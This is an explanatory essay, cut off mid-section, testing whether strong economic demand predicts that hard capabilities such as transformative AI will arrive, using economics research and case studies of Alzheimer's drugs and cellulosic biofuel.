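# Does Strong Economic Demand Reliably Predict That a Hard AI Capability Will Arrive?

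## What the demand inference claims and how a case can test it

People often infer that someone will build a capability because it would be very valuable. This is the demand inference, and it may or may not include a date. For example, a machine that could drive, sew or write software as well as a skilled person would save its buyers enormous sums, so people conclude that someone will make one. Demand means what buyers, investors or governments would pay for a capability if it existed.

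The inference matters most today in forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by doing most human work. Few products could be worth more than a substitute for most paid work, and some forecasters treat that value as nearly enough reason to expect one. Economists have a more general version called demand-pull, the view that market demand is the main cause of invention. Researchers in several fields took it up in the 1960s, according to *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the idea.

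The demand inference is partly right. *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, from Roots of Progress, offers a simple model in which an invention will not happen if it is technically impossible or has no market. Electric light had to wait for electromagnetism, and antibiotics for the germ theory of disease, however much people wanted them. Anyone who relies on the demand inference checks that there is a market and assumes that the invention is already technically possible, or that money will make it so.

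### Four steps, each of which can fail

According to the demand inference, a capability's economic value attracts money, the money buys research effort, and the effort removes the technical barrier by some date. A technical barrier here means missing knowledge, or a physical, cost or reliability limit, of a kind that extra spending does not quickly remove.

A capability can be very valuable to the world without earning much for anyone able to build it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of covid vaccines. Having them two months earlier would have prevented many deaths, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have collected much of that value. Investors also miss value they could capture. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts that Western Union turned down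 the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000.

More funding may not lead to more research on what people want. In the surveys that Rosenberg cites, around 80 percent of industrial research and development went into improving existing products. And where few people can do the work, new money bids up their pay. Luke Drago makes this point about AI in *Technocalvinism*, where he writes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, the researcher refused, and the company reportedly had to add another half a billion.

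Medicine before 1850 is one of the clearest historical failures of the third step, from effort to a broken barrier. In *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997) notes that the wish to survive, avoid pain and keep one's children alive is partly biological, and so more or less constant. New diseases kept renewing it. Yet he judges that by 1850 people could understand, avoid and cure disease little better than in Galen's time, under the Roman Empire. The few successes were lucky and did not generalise. Edward Jenner discovered smallpox vaccination in 1798, but for almost a century nobody conquered another disease the same way. Physicians had plenty of patients, but more effort could achieve little because they had no sound idea of what caused infection.

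The date can slip even when everything else goes right. Einstein worked out the physics behind the laser in 1916, Rosenberg notes, some 45 years before anyone turned it into a technology. The writer Brian Potter, in a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, reports a historian's finding that the ingredients of the maser, the laser's forerunner, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter thinks such waits might be common, and goes no further than "might". (Nobody was clamouring for a laser in 1916, so the example bears on how long the gap can last, and not on what demand does to it.)

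Doubts compound along the chain. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier steps held, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time (the 80 percent is invented for illustration).

### Some day, by a date, or merely likelier

How much a failure counts against the demand inference depends on what the forecaster meant. If the claim is that a capability in strong demand will arrive some day, no case can refute it, because the capability could still arrive later. The lack of a deadline also makes the claim little use for planning. If the claim is that the capability will arrive by a stated date, one missed date can refute it. The most modest claim is that demand makes arrival more likely. A single case can neither refute nor establish this, so testing it requires comparing technologies in stronger and weaker demand, including those that never arrived.

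People slide between these. They defend "some day" in argument and then invest, hire or legislate as if they had established "by 2030".

A dated claim also needs a definition of arrival. Here, arrival means the first time a capability works at the reliability and cost that buyers asked for, under conditions stated in advance. Deployment is the later spread of that capability into ordinary use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also treats the step from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption as having its own time scale. There can be a long gap before arrival as well as after it. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and Rosenberg observes that any device built that way was bound to be unreliable. Someone who dated the arrival of computing from ENIAC would judge the same forecast differently from someone who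 dated it from the first machine a business could depend on.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest recent statement of the inference in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They argue that AI agents that fully replace human workers will inevitably come, because such agents will be so much more useful than tools that only assist. They also argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

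Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions as evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers on almost identical telephones on the same day in February 1876. Barnett and colleagues also cite similarities between civilisations that had no contact. The society Hernán Cortés met in Mexico in 1519 had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency and a tax bureaucracy. They conclude that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They add a case from AI. By their estimate, the computing power needed to train a model like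 OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The writer Kevin Kelly had already used both kinds of evidence in *Progression of the Inevitable*, where he admitted that nobody could have indisputable proof without a time machine.

The argument is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Barnett and colleagues write that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" fix the future, so the incentives operate only within the constraints. They concede that societies can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, and they reserve the strong claim for technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages. They give no date, so this is the "some day" version of the demand inference. For AI, it rests on a premise about the barrier, that a machine can in principle perform any task. Demand cannot establish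 that premise, and "in principle" leaves cost, reliability and timing open.

### What the record of inventions leaves out

Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence for the demand inference than it looks, because lists of simultaneous inventions include only successes. If ten teams pursue a process that is chemically impossible, or that nobody will understand for another century, all ten fail and their attempts don't appear on the lists. The lists therefore can't show what share of wanted inventions arrive.

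Even among successes, the lists show only that duplication is possible. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy examines how often it happens. Ogburn and Thomas had compiled nearly 150 examples in 1922, but studies that begin from a whole population of work find few. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models confidentially before publication, more than one team independently discovered 2.9 percent of proteins. A 1966 survey of academics implies a rate of about 2.5 percent per project. The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, compared with some 6.3 million patents, or about 0.02 percent. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing a given idea stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, an idea that its author drops has a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being unpublished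 twenty years later.

One of his findings supports Mechanize's argument. Independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will be big, and an artificial worker is certainly one of those. But having more people work on a problem makes independent discovery more likely only if the problem can be solved.

Drago disputes the convergence. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Incas used llamas as pack animals but never hitched them to carts. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two millennia, and many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the bureaucratic state. A defender can answer that carts, good concrete and states eventually reached all these places. Drago calls that answer unfalsifiable because it replaces a claim about invention with one about diffusion. If the Romans had never made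 their concrete, nobody would know that anything was missing. He adds that a defender can also dismiss any possible technology that fails to appear by saying it cannot have been decisive. Likewise, if people judge how strong demand was after seeing the outcome, their judgment will always fit the outcome.

His examples vary in strength. The Aztec wheel was invented but went unused, which is evidence against the view that efficient tools always spread, but much weaker evidence against the view that they always get invented. He also mainly asks whether people can steer technology, rather than whether demand predicts it. His logical point about unfalsifiability holds despite both problems.

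### The older quarrel among economists

The Mechanize argument combines two ideas once held by opposing camps. Ogburn and his followers held that inventions grow out of earlier knowledge in a way that makes them nearly inevitable. The economist Jacob Schmookler thought this left out economic incentives. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) asked the Ogburn school what determines the lag between having the necessary knowledge and having the invention, and why only some of the possible inventions appear. He expected to find the answers mainly in anticipated costs and benefits. In American railroads, patents rose and fell with investment for about a century. The turning points in patents mostly came one to three years after those in investment. Even allowing for delays at the patent office, this made it unlikely that increases in invention were causing the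 increases in investment.

Schmookler later compared up to 23 industries. According to Scherer's summary in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents on equipment for each industry's use. This close fit made demand look like the main force behind invention.

In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, Rosenberg (1974) objected that Schmookler had in effect assumed every industry could get as many inventions as it would pay for, at the same price. Branches of science develop at different speeds, so inventions are not equally possible in every industry. Rosenberg concluded that one has to study failures to find out how much the supply side matters.

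Scherer then quantified the disagreement using 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations. An industry's sales, his proxy for demand, explained 24 percent of the variation in how many patents each industry produced. Before running any analysis, he had also sorted the industries by the richness of their technical knowledge, and including this factor raised the figure to 81 percent. Electronics and organic chemicals yielded many more patents per million dollars of sales than mechanical industries did, while sugar refining, weaving and cement making yielded fewer. Investment by the industries that used new equipment still explained a substantial 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents, though this was well below Schmookler's figures. But patent counts, like lists of simultaneous inventions, include only what somebody has already invented, and thousands of modest improvements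 are poor evidence that one particular hard invention is within reach.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) made a broader criticism in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, which reviewed studies that credited market demand with "calling forth" innovations. They found that most of these studies defined demand so broadly that it included other influences and bore little resemblance to the economic concept. Economists define demand as how much buyers would purchase at each price, whereas a need is just something people would be better off having. If need is treated as demand, every successful product confirms the theory, since someone must have needed it, and it becomes easy to overlook that most failed products addressed a need too. Mowery and Rosenberg also criticized the studies for selecting cases by their outcomes and for drawing conclusions about invention from evidence about diffusion.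 They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient.

Schmookler did not claim that demand predicts when an invention will arrive. In another paper, he described "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand", which is weak support for a forecast based on demand.

### Why strong demand moves a forecast so little

How far evidence of strong demand should shift an estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common strong demand is among technologies that arrived than among those that did not. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 technologies arrive, and strong demand is present for 90 percent of those that arrive and 60 percent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

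| Invented numbers | Arrived | Did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| No strong demand | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 66 technologies with strong demand, 18 arrived, or about 27 percent. A forecaster who starts at 20 percent and then learns that demand is strong should therefore move to 27 percent. Raising the estimate from 20 to 80 percent would require a likelihood ratio of 16, which means that strong demand would have to have been present in fewer than 6 percent of the failures. That is hard to believe, because people seldom spend years and large sums of money on something difficult that nobody wants, so most serious attempts that failed will have had strong demand behind them.

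A lack of demand is a more reliable sign that a technology won't arrive than strong demand is that it will. In the table, only 2 of the 34 technologies without demand arrived, about 6 percent. But a lack of demand can still mislead, because buyers often don't foresee a technology's uses. Rosenberg reports that lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser on the grounds that light had never mattered to communications.

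The problem is worse when forecasters consider only technologies that people badly want, as they mostly do. Within that group, strong demand is present whether or not the technology later arrives, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and it should not change the forecast. Only differences in the amount of demand could still be informative (research on medicines has measured the effect of a larger market).

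Experts also misjudge the remaining factor, the state of the barrier. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences declared a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed little more than one. Within a year, according to Rosenberg, the British were running a turbine that weighed four-tenths of a pound per horsepower. We therefore need to check what happened, even when experts confidently explain why something cannot work.

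### What a case has to show

A case can test the inference only if the evidence on four points is good enough:

- **Demand.** Someone committed money, offered a price or passed a law requiring purchase, and did so before the outcome was known. Remarks that the thing would be useful establish a need and no more.
- **Target.** The people who wanted or promised the capability said what it had to do, and preferably how reliably, at what cost and by when.
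- **Barrier.** Engineers or scientists can point to what stood in the way. If the only sign of a barrier is that the product never came, then "the barrier was too hard" explains nothing.
- **Outcome.** By the stated date the capability had arrived, had partly arrived or had not. Deployment gets a separate entry.

Technologies that people chose to hold back do not qualify as test cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects examples, with rough estimates of the value forgone. The largest is geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the climate. AI Impacts puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even the research. Another example is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which ethics boards and medical norms keep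 rare. Both examples suggest that large value does not guarantee a technology, but they were held back because people objected to them. Counting them as engineering failures would make demand look like a worse guide to technical success than it is.

It is not always clear whether a technology was held back by choice or by cost. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further building. A workable test is whether a willing builder with money was free to try.

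Six cases meet these conditions closely enough to be useful: drugs for Alzheimer's disease, fuel from inedible plant matter, machine translation, automatic programming, driverless cars, and robots for sewing and housework. They can show which step failed and, where the technology eventually arrived, what had changed by then. Because there are only six and they were hand-picked, they cannot provide a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a defined group, which requires a count over a much larger set.

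## Medicines: what a larger market buys, and the case of Alzheimer's disease

Economists have measured how the number of new medicines responds to demand. Their usual measure is the elasticity of innovation, the percentage change in new products when the expected market grows by one percent. A market that is 10 percent larger brings 10 percent more new drugs if the elasticity is 1, and 2 percent more if it is 0.2.

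### Population ageing as a natural experiment

Comparing large drug markets with small ones is a misleading way to test whether larger markets lead to more new drugs, because a good drug enlarges its own market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2003) avoids this problem by using population ageing. Fifty-year-olds take different medicines from twenty-year-olds, so ageing changes the size of drug markets, and drug companies have almost no influence over it.

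They sorted prescription drugs into 34 categories. From household surveys in the late 1990s they worked out how much each age group spent on each category, and they assumed that this pattern had held since 1970. Only the size and income of the age groups then changed over time. The potential market for drug category c at time t is

M(c,t) = Σ u(c,a) × p(a,t)

where u(c,a) is the share of its spending that age group a devotes to the category, p(a,t) is that group's total income, and the sum runs over five age groups. As the baby boomers moved from their twenties into their thirties and forties, the calculated market for the drugs of middle age grew, whatever laboratories were discovering.

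Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent larger potential market was associated with 4 to 6 percent more new drugs. The estimate barely changed when they controlled for federal research funding, the years of life lost to each group of diseases, and earlier trends in approvals. This is good evidence that demand affects how many new drugs are developed.

This is weaker evidence about new capabilities, because the count of new drugs included generics, which are copies of existing medicines. The elasticity was 7.7 for generics and 4.4 for all other drugs. Acemoglu and Linn also analyzed the 190 drugs that contained a new molecule and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had marked as a significant improvement. Their estimate for these drugs was about 4.1 with a standard error of 3.5, so they could not rule out an effect of zero.

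Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response, an elasticity of 0.23. They counted only drugs with a new active ingredient and measured revenue in 14 countries, using population, deaths and national income to isolate changes in demand that the drugs had not caused. They estimated that one more drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over its commercial life, and compared this with companies' costs. Developing a drug cost roughly $800 million to $1 billion, including failures, and making, distributing and marketing it took about half of revenue. A new drug therefore had to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to cover these costs, not far below their estimate.

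### What doubling the market would do

If the elasticity is ε and the market grows by a factor of k, the number of new drugs grows by a factor of k^ε. At an elasticity of 0.23, doubling the market produces 17 percent more new drugs, since 2^0.23 is about 1.17. For the number of new drugs to double, the market would have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/ε).

| Elasticity | Extra drugs if the market doubles | Market growth needed to double new drugs |
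|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 17% | 20-fold |
| 0.58 | 49% | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | 100% | 2-fold |
| 1.5 | 183% | 1.6-fold |
| 4 | 1,500% | 1.2-fold |

The last row is absurd, and it shows the danger of applying an estimate based on modest changes to a doubling. Dubois and colleagues had a more basic objection to a figure of 4. It seems to imply that each additional drug gets cheaper to invent as companies invent more of them, but the industry has experienced the opposite.

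Much of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from differences in what the economists measured, which Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) review in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*. Acemoglu and Linn used a potential market calculated from demographics, and they noted that when it grew by 1 percent, the actual market grew by about 4 percent. Dividing by four brings their elasticity down to between 1 and 1.5. Dubois and colleagues used worldwide revenue, although drugs earn higher margins in the United States, which accounted for about 40 percent of sales. If only American revenue motivated companies, the elasticity for American revenue would be 0.23 / 0.4, or 0.58. Dubois and colleagues also observed only 11 years of sales and filled in the rest of each drug's lifetime sales from averages, which may have pushed their estimate towards zero.

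After these adjustments, Filson and colleagues suggest a long-run elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5 for American revenue. They add that no single value fits every context.

A larger market does bring more drugs, but no row of the table shows whether a treatment for a particular disease will arrive. Acemoglu and Linn's model includes a term for how hard it is to make progress in each category of drug. Their method removes permanent differences in difficulty by comparing each category only with itself over time. That was the right choice for isolating the effect of demand, but it leaves the elasticity without the information a forecaster lacks about which diseases are hard to treat.

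The estimates also average over very different fields. Dubois and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.07 for blood drugs and 0.41 for eye and ear drugs. The extra revenue needed for one more drug ranged from about $150 million to more than $15 billion. Drugs for the nervous system, the class that includes Alzheimer's treatments, appeared to be among the most responsive to market size, with an elasticity of 0.40 and about $390 million in extra revenue per additional drug. But the class also contains antidepressants, painkillers and epilepsy drugs, and companies can respond to a growing market by adding to the types that already work. The figures for the whole class could therefore have misled anyone predicting how quickly a growing market would produce new Alzheimer's drugs.

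An elasticity also measures growth as a percentage of what the industry already produces, so if no drug for a disease works, a 17 percent increase adds no working drugs.

### When money meets low productivity

Between a larger market and a new drug comes research. Myers and Pauly (2019), in *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D*, studied how much the drug industry gets for its research money. They used the equation

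N = αR^β

where N is the number of new drugs and R is research spending. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when spending rises by 1 percent. The multiplier α is productivity: when α halves, the same spending yields half as many drugs.

Growth in demand could explain between a third and nearly all of the growth in the industry's research spending since 1980. Larger markets attracted money and the money went into research, so the early steps of the demand inference held. β stayed about the same, but α fell significantly. Other researchers have estimated that the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose nearly sixfold, after inflation, between the 1980s and the 2000s.

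Myers and Pauly think demand itself caused part of the fall. In an earlier version, Pauly and Myers (2016), in *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, explain why with an argument that the economist David Ricardo made about farmland. When people want more grain, farmers start to plough poorer fields, and the average yield falls although nobody has become worse at farming. In the same way, a larger market makes it worth pursuing drug ideas that used to look too expensive or too unlikely to succeed. Basic research can supply new good ideas, but demand had grown faster than the supply. (One weakness is that the industry stopped reporting spending by type of drug after 2000, so Myers and Pauly had to predict the later figures from demand.)

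The equation also shows how quickly the spending needed to produce the same number of drugs grows as α falls. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5. If α falls by half, spending must quadruple. If α falls to a tenth, spending must rise a hundredfold, and if it falls to a thousandth, spending must rise a millionfold. As long as α is above zero, some sum would in principle be enough, but that sum soon exceeds what any company or government has. If α is zero, because nobody knows what to aim at, N is zero however large R is.

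Medicine before about 1850 came close to this, and Mokyr explains that even its few successes led to no further progress because people knew that some remedies worked but not why. His fullest example is scurvy. The Dutch East India Company was growing citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-seventeenth century, yet Europeans kept discovering and forgetting the remedy. Captain Cook kept his crew free of scurvy by trying several measures at once, so nobody could tell which had helped. The British Navy made citrus fruit compulsory in 1795, but scurvy persisted in prisons and poorhouses and returned in the Crimean War because people still blamed foul air or other causes.

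A scientific advance then set back progress on scurvy for a while. Once researchers accepted that germs cause many diseases, some spent decades looking for one that caused scurvy. Work published from 1907 onwards established that the cause was a missing nutrient, and chemists isolated the nutrient between 1928 and 1932.

The same germ theory greatly improved the prospects for fighting diseases that germs do cause. Europe took about three centuries to get rid of plague. Cholera first reached Europe in 1829, and by the 1850s investigators understood how it spread well enough to begin preventing it. People had no less reason to fear plague than cholera, so a difference in demand cannot explain the difference in speed. Progress against cholera was faster because investigators had become able to study a disease systematically.

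In the late 1990s, Mokyr mentioned a forecast by President Clinton that AIDS would be curable or wholly preventable within ten years. Mokyr thought the forecast reflected a sense that only a few pieces of knowledge were missing. Ten years later there was no cure or vaccine, although drugs had made the infection survivable for people who could get them. Treatment for Alzheimer's disease has followed a similar course, but progress started more slowly and has helped patients less.

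### Alzheimer's disease: a large market with a date attached

Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory and then the ability to live independently. The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and that Alzheimer's contributes to 60 to 70 percent of cases. Most patients are old, so population ageing has enlarged the market for treatments in the way Acemoglu and Linn describe.

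Governments also set targets for 2025. In 2012 the US government published a national plan whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by that year. At a summit in London in 2013, the G8 countries pledged to aim for a cure or a disease-modifying therapy for dementia by 2025. A disease-modifying therapy changes the course of an illness, whereas the drugs then on sale only eased symptoms for a time. US government spending on Alzheimer's research rose from roughly half a billion dollars a year in the early 2010s to more than three billion a decade later.

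Companies had committed large sums long before the plan. Jeffrey Cummings, a neurologist who tracks Alzheimer's trials, and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that private firms had spent $42.5 billion on clinical research into the disease since 1995. More than half of that went to phase 3 trials, the large final tests before a company applies for approval.

An earlier count by Cummings and colleagues, published in 2014, found 413 trials of 244 drug candidates between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved only one, memantine, which treats symptoms. The failure rate was 99.6 percent, far higher than in medicine as a whole. Some of the 244 were still in trials when the count ended, so the final rate could have been at most slightly lower. After approving memantine in 2003, the FDA approved no Alzheimer's drug with a new active ingredient until 2021.

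The market grew during that gap. In 2003 Congress passed a law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Filson and colleagues give Alzheimer's as an example of a disease for which this mattered a great deal. They cite an analysis by Blume-Kohout and Sood that compared drug classes with many Medicare patients to classes with few. By 2008 to 2010, the number of drugs entering the first stage of human trials was 51 percent higher than earlier trends would have predicted. Companies responded to the larger market by trying more drugs, but the Alzheimer's trials kept failing.

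### The amyloid hypothesis and the slow return of evidence

For most of this period researchers did have a theory of the cause. Amyloid-beta is a fragment of protein that collects in clumps, called plaques, between the brain cells of people with Alzheimer's. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, this build-up starts the disease, then a second protein, tau, forms tangles inside the cells, and the cells die. If the hypothesis is right, a drug that prevents or removes amyloid should slow or stop the disease.

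Companies that invested in amyloid drugs had good evidence for doing so, and the best of it came from genetics. Rare mutations that increase the production of harmful forms of amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid is made from, and they often develop the disease at an early age. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a mutation that reduces amyloid production and protects its carriers against the disease.

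Their drugs failed anyway. In 2010 Eli Lilly stopped trials of semagacestat, which blocked amyloid production, because patients taking it got worse. Bapineuzumab and solanezumab, two antibodies meant to clear amyloid, failed in large trials in 2012. Critics concluded that amyloid was the wrong target. Defenders of the amyloid theory answered that the antibodies had removed too little of it or that doctors had given them too late. They also pointed out that the trials had enrolled some people with no amyloid build-up, because brain scans that could detect it were not yet routine.

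Each of these replies was reasonable, and testing any of them took years. Amyloid begins to accumulate a decade or two before symptoms appear. Once symptoms appear, patients decline slowly and at very different rates, so a trial needs well over a thousand people and about 18 months to detect a modest benefit. Testing the idea that treatment had come too late took even longer. In 2014, researchers began enrolling people who had amyloid but no symptoms in a trial of solanezumab. They followed them for four and a half years and reported in 2023 that the drug had not slowed decline.

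At that speed, researchers may get only a handful of decisive results in twenty years. Companies can and did run several trials at once, but each new round has to wait for the results of the last. Spending more doesn't speed up the decline in patients that the trials have to measure. Long trials also discourage investment. Pauly and Myers cite research by Budish and colleagues, which found that companies neglect early-stage cancer because its trials must follow patients for longer. If defenders of the amyloid hypothesis are right that treatment should start early, the most promising treatment for Alzheimer's is also the slowest to test.

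### Lecanemab and donanemab

A drug's approval does not always mean that the capability has arrived. The first drug to reach the market based on the amyloid hypothesis was Biogen's antibody aducanumab. Biogen halted two large trials of it in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure, then argued from fuller data that one of them had succeeded. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it removed plaques, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed a benefit to patients. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year. Medicare refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

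Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had better evidence. Their trials measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning on which a higher score is worse. In the lecanemab trial, which enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points over 18 months and patients on the drug by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27 percent. In the donanemab trial, which enrolled 1,736 people, patients on placebo worsened by 2.42 points over 76 weeks and patients on the drug by 1.72, a difference of 0.70 points, or 29 percent. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023 and approved donanemab a year later.

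If decline is steady, the placebo patients in the lecanemab trial had worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months. Patients on the drug took 18 months to worsen by the same amount, so the drug delayed their decline by about five months. The same calculation for donanemab also gives about five months.

The treatments are burdensome. Patients need regular infusions, and they need repeated brain scans because the drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. About 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent of those on donanemab had swelling, usually without symptoms, but a few patients died. European regulators initially refused both drugs. They reversed their decision on lecanemab first, and BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease* reports that they later cleared donanemab too.

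The approvals can be read as late delivery. After three decades and tens of billions of dollars, companies had drugs that changed the course of the disease, developed by pursuing the hypothesis that genetic evidence had supported. The G8 had asked for a cure or a disease-modifying therapy by 2025, and lecanemab met the second goal two years early. The benefit may also grow with time, since slower decline widens the gap between treated and untreated patients each year. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (November 2026) reported that lecanemab's effect may last for five years. The evidence beyond 18 months is weaker, however, because the placebo comparison ended then, when patients on placebo could switch to the drug.

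The other reading is that the drugs do far less than people wanted. Patients and their families hoped to stop the disease or regain lost abilities, but people on these drugs continue to get worse. A research group led by Scott Andrews estimated in 2019 that a doctor notices a meaningful change in a patient when the score worsens by about one to two points, which is more than either drug saved on average. Defenders reasonably reply that a threshold for noticing decline in one person is the wrong test for an average difference between two groups. The threshold does not prove that the benefit is worthless, but it does suggest that many families would struggle to see it.

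The second reading fits the evidence better if arrival means delivering what buyers asked for. The American plan called for preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025, and no drug prevented it by then. Slowing the disease by less than a third, in early-stage patients who can tolerate the treatment, only partly meets that goal. The G8 target was easier to meet because it allowed any therapy that changed the disease's course, however slightly. A forecaster who predicted "a disease-modifying drug by 2025" would therefore have been right, but would have been mostly wrong to predict "an effective treatment" by the same date.

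### Trials in late 2026

Private investment in Alzheimer's drugs has continued. BioPharma Dive's collection of reports includes a new Alzheimer's company with $175 million of venture capital and Sanofi's purchase of another firm for its experimental drug, though it also includes GSK's decision to end a partnership on brain drugs. Drugs have also continued to fail. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, had not slowed Alzheimer's in two large trials. A year later, companies presented results at the field's main conference on clinical trials. *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (pharmaphorum, 2026) called the data on several candidates encouraging but also reported some disappointments.

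The most striking result there came from diranersen, which reduces the brain's production of tau, a different protein from the one lecanemab and donanemab target. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that people on the 60-milligram dose declined 38 percent less over 96 weeks than people who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. These figures imply that the placebo group worsened by about 2.9 points and the treated group by about 1.8. If decline was steady, the drug delayed it by about eight months.

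That is a larger effect than either approved antibody showed, but comparisons between trials are unreliable because the patients differ. The result also comes from an interim analysis of a phase 2 trial, which is smaller than the trials behind the two approvals. It is for the dose that looked best, and picking a dose after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the benefit. A phase 3 trial could settle the matter, but researchers would again have to wait for patients to decline.

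## Cellulosic biofuel: a market guaranteed by law

Cellulosic biofuel is made from plant material that people cannot eat, such as straw, wood chips, maize stalks and tall grasses. In 2007 the United States passed a law requiring fuel suppliers to buy it in amounts that would rise every year until 2022, although nobody was yet producing it commercially. Forecasters usually have to guess what buyers would pay for a capability that doesn't exist. In this case Congress set the quantities and dates in advance, so weak demand is a less likely explanation for what followed.

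### Why stalks are harder to ferment than kernels

Most American ethanol comes from maize kernels, which are mainly starch. Starch is a chain of glucose that the plant stores as food for its seedling, so it breaks down easily. A distillery grinds the kernels, cooks them in water and adds cheap enzymes that cut the starch into glucose, which yeast turns into ethanol.

Stalks and wood also contain plenty of glucose, but it is in cellulose, which holds the plant up. Cellulose chains pack tightly into fibres alongside a second carbohydrate, hemicellulose. Lignin, which stiffens wood, encloses both and makes them harder to reach, according to *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

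A producer therefore has to break the material open with heat, steam or acid before enzymes can work on it. The enzymes act more slowly than they do on starch, and the producer needs far more of them. Ordinary yeast cannot ferment the sugars from hemicellulose, so the producer needs modified yeast, and by-products of the first step can poison that yeast. Some companies instead heated the material into a gas or an oil and converted that into fuel. Both methods require gathering and storing huge amounts of bulky material, often with soil and stones in it.

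The 20 experts GAO consulted in 2016 considered cellulosic ethanol technologically well understood but too expensive to produce. The technical barrier was producing it cheaply and reliably at full scale.

### What the law promised

The 2007 law called for 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, a billion in 2013 and 16 billion in 2022. To qualify, a fuel's greenhouse gas emissions had to be at least 60 percent lower than those of the gasoline or diesel it replaced. One of the largest plants companies later built could produce 25 million gallons a year. Supplying 16 billion gallons would have taken 640 plants of that size.

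*The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the law with tradable credits. Each gallon of renewable fuel comes with a credit, which can be traded separately once the fuel is blended into gasoline or diesel. Every year, refiners and importers must give EPA enough credits to cover their share of the national requirement. They can earn credits by blending fuel themselves or buy them from others. A cellulosic credit counts towards three requirements at once (cellulosic, advanced and total renewable fuel), so it can be worth more than a credit for maize ethanol.

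Congress also planned for a shortfall. If EPA projected that production would be lower than the volume in the law, it had to reduce the requirement to the projected amount and offer waiver credits, which refiners could buy in place of cellulosic credits. The law set the price of a waiver credit at $3.00 minus the wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline, or 25 cents if that was higher, with both amounts adjusted for inflation. This limited what refiners would pay for cellulosic credits, so Congress had in effect promised producers a buyer only up to a certain price.

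### Required and actual volumes

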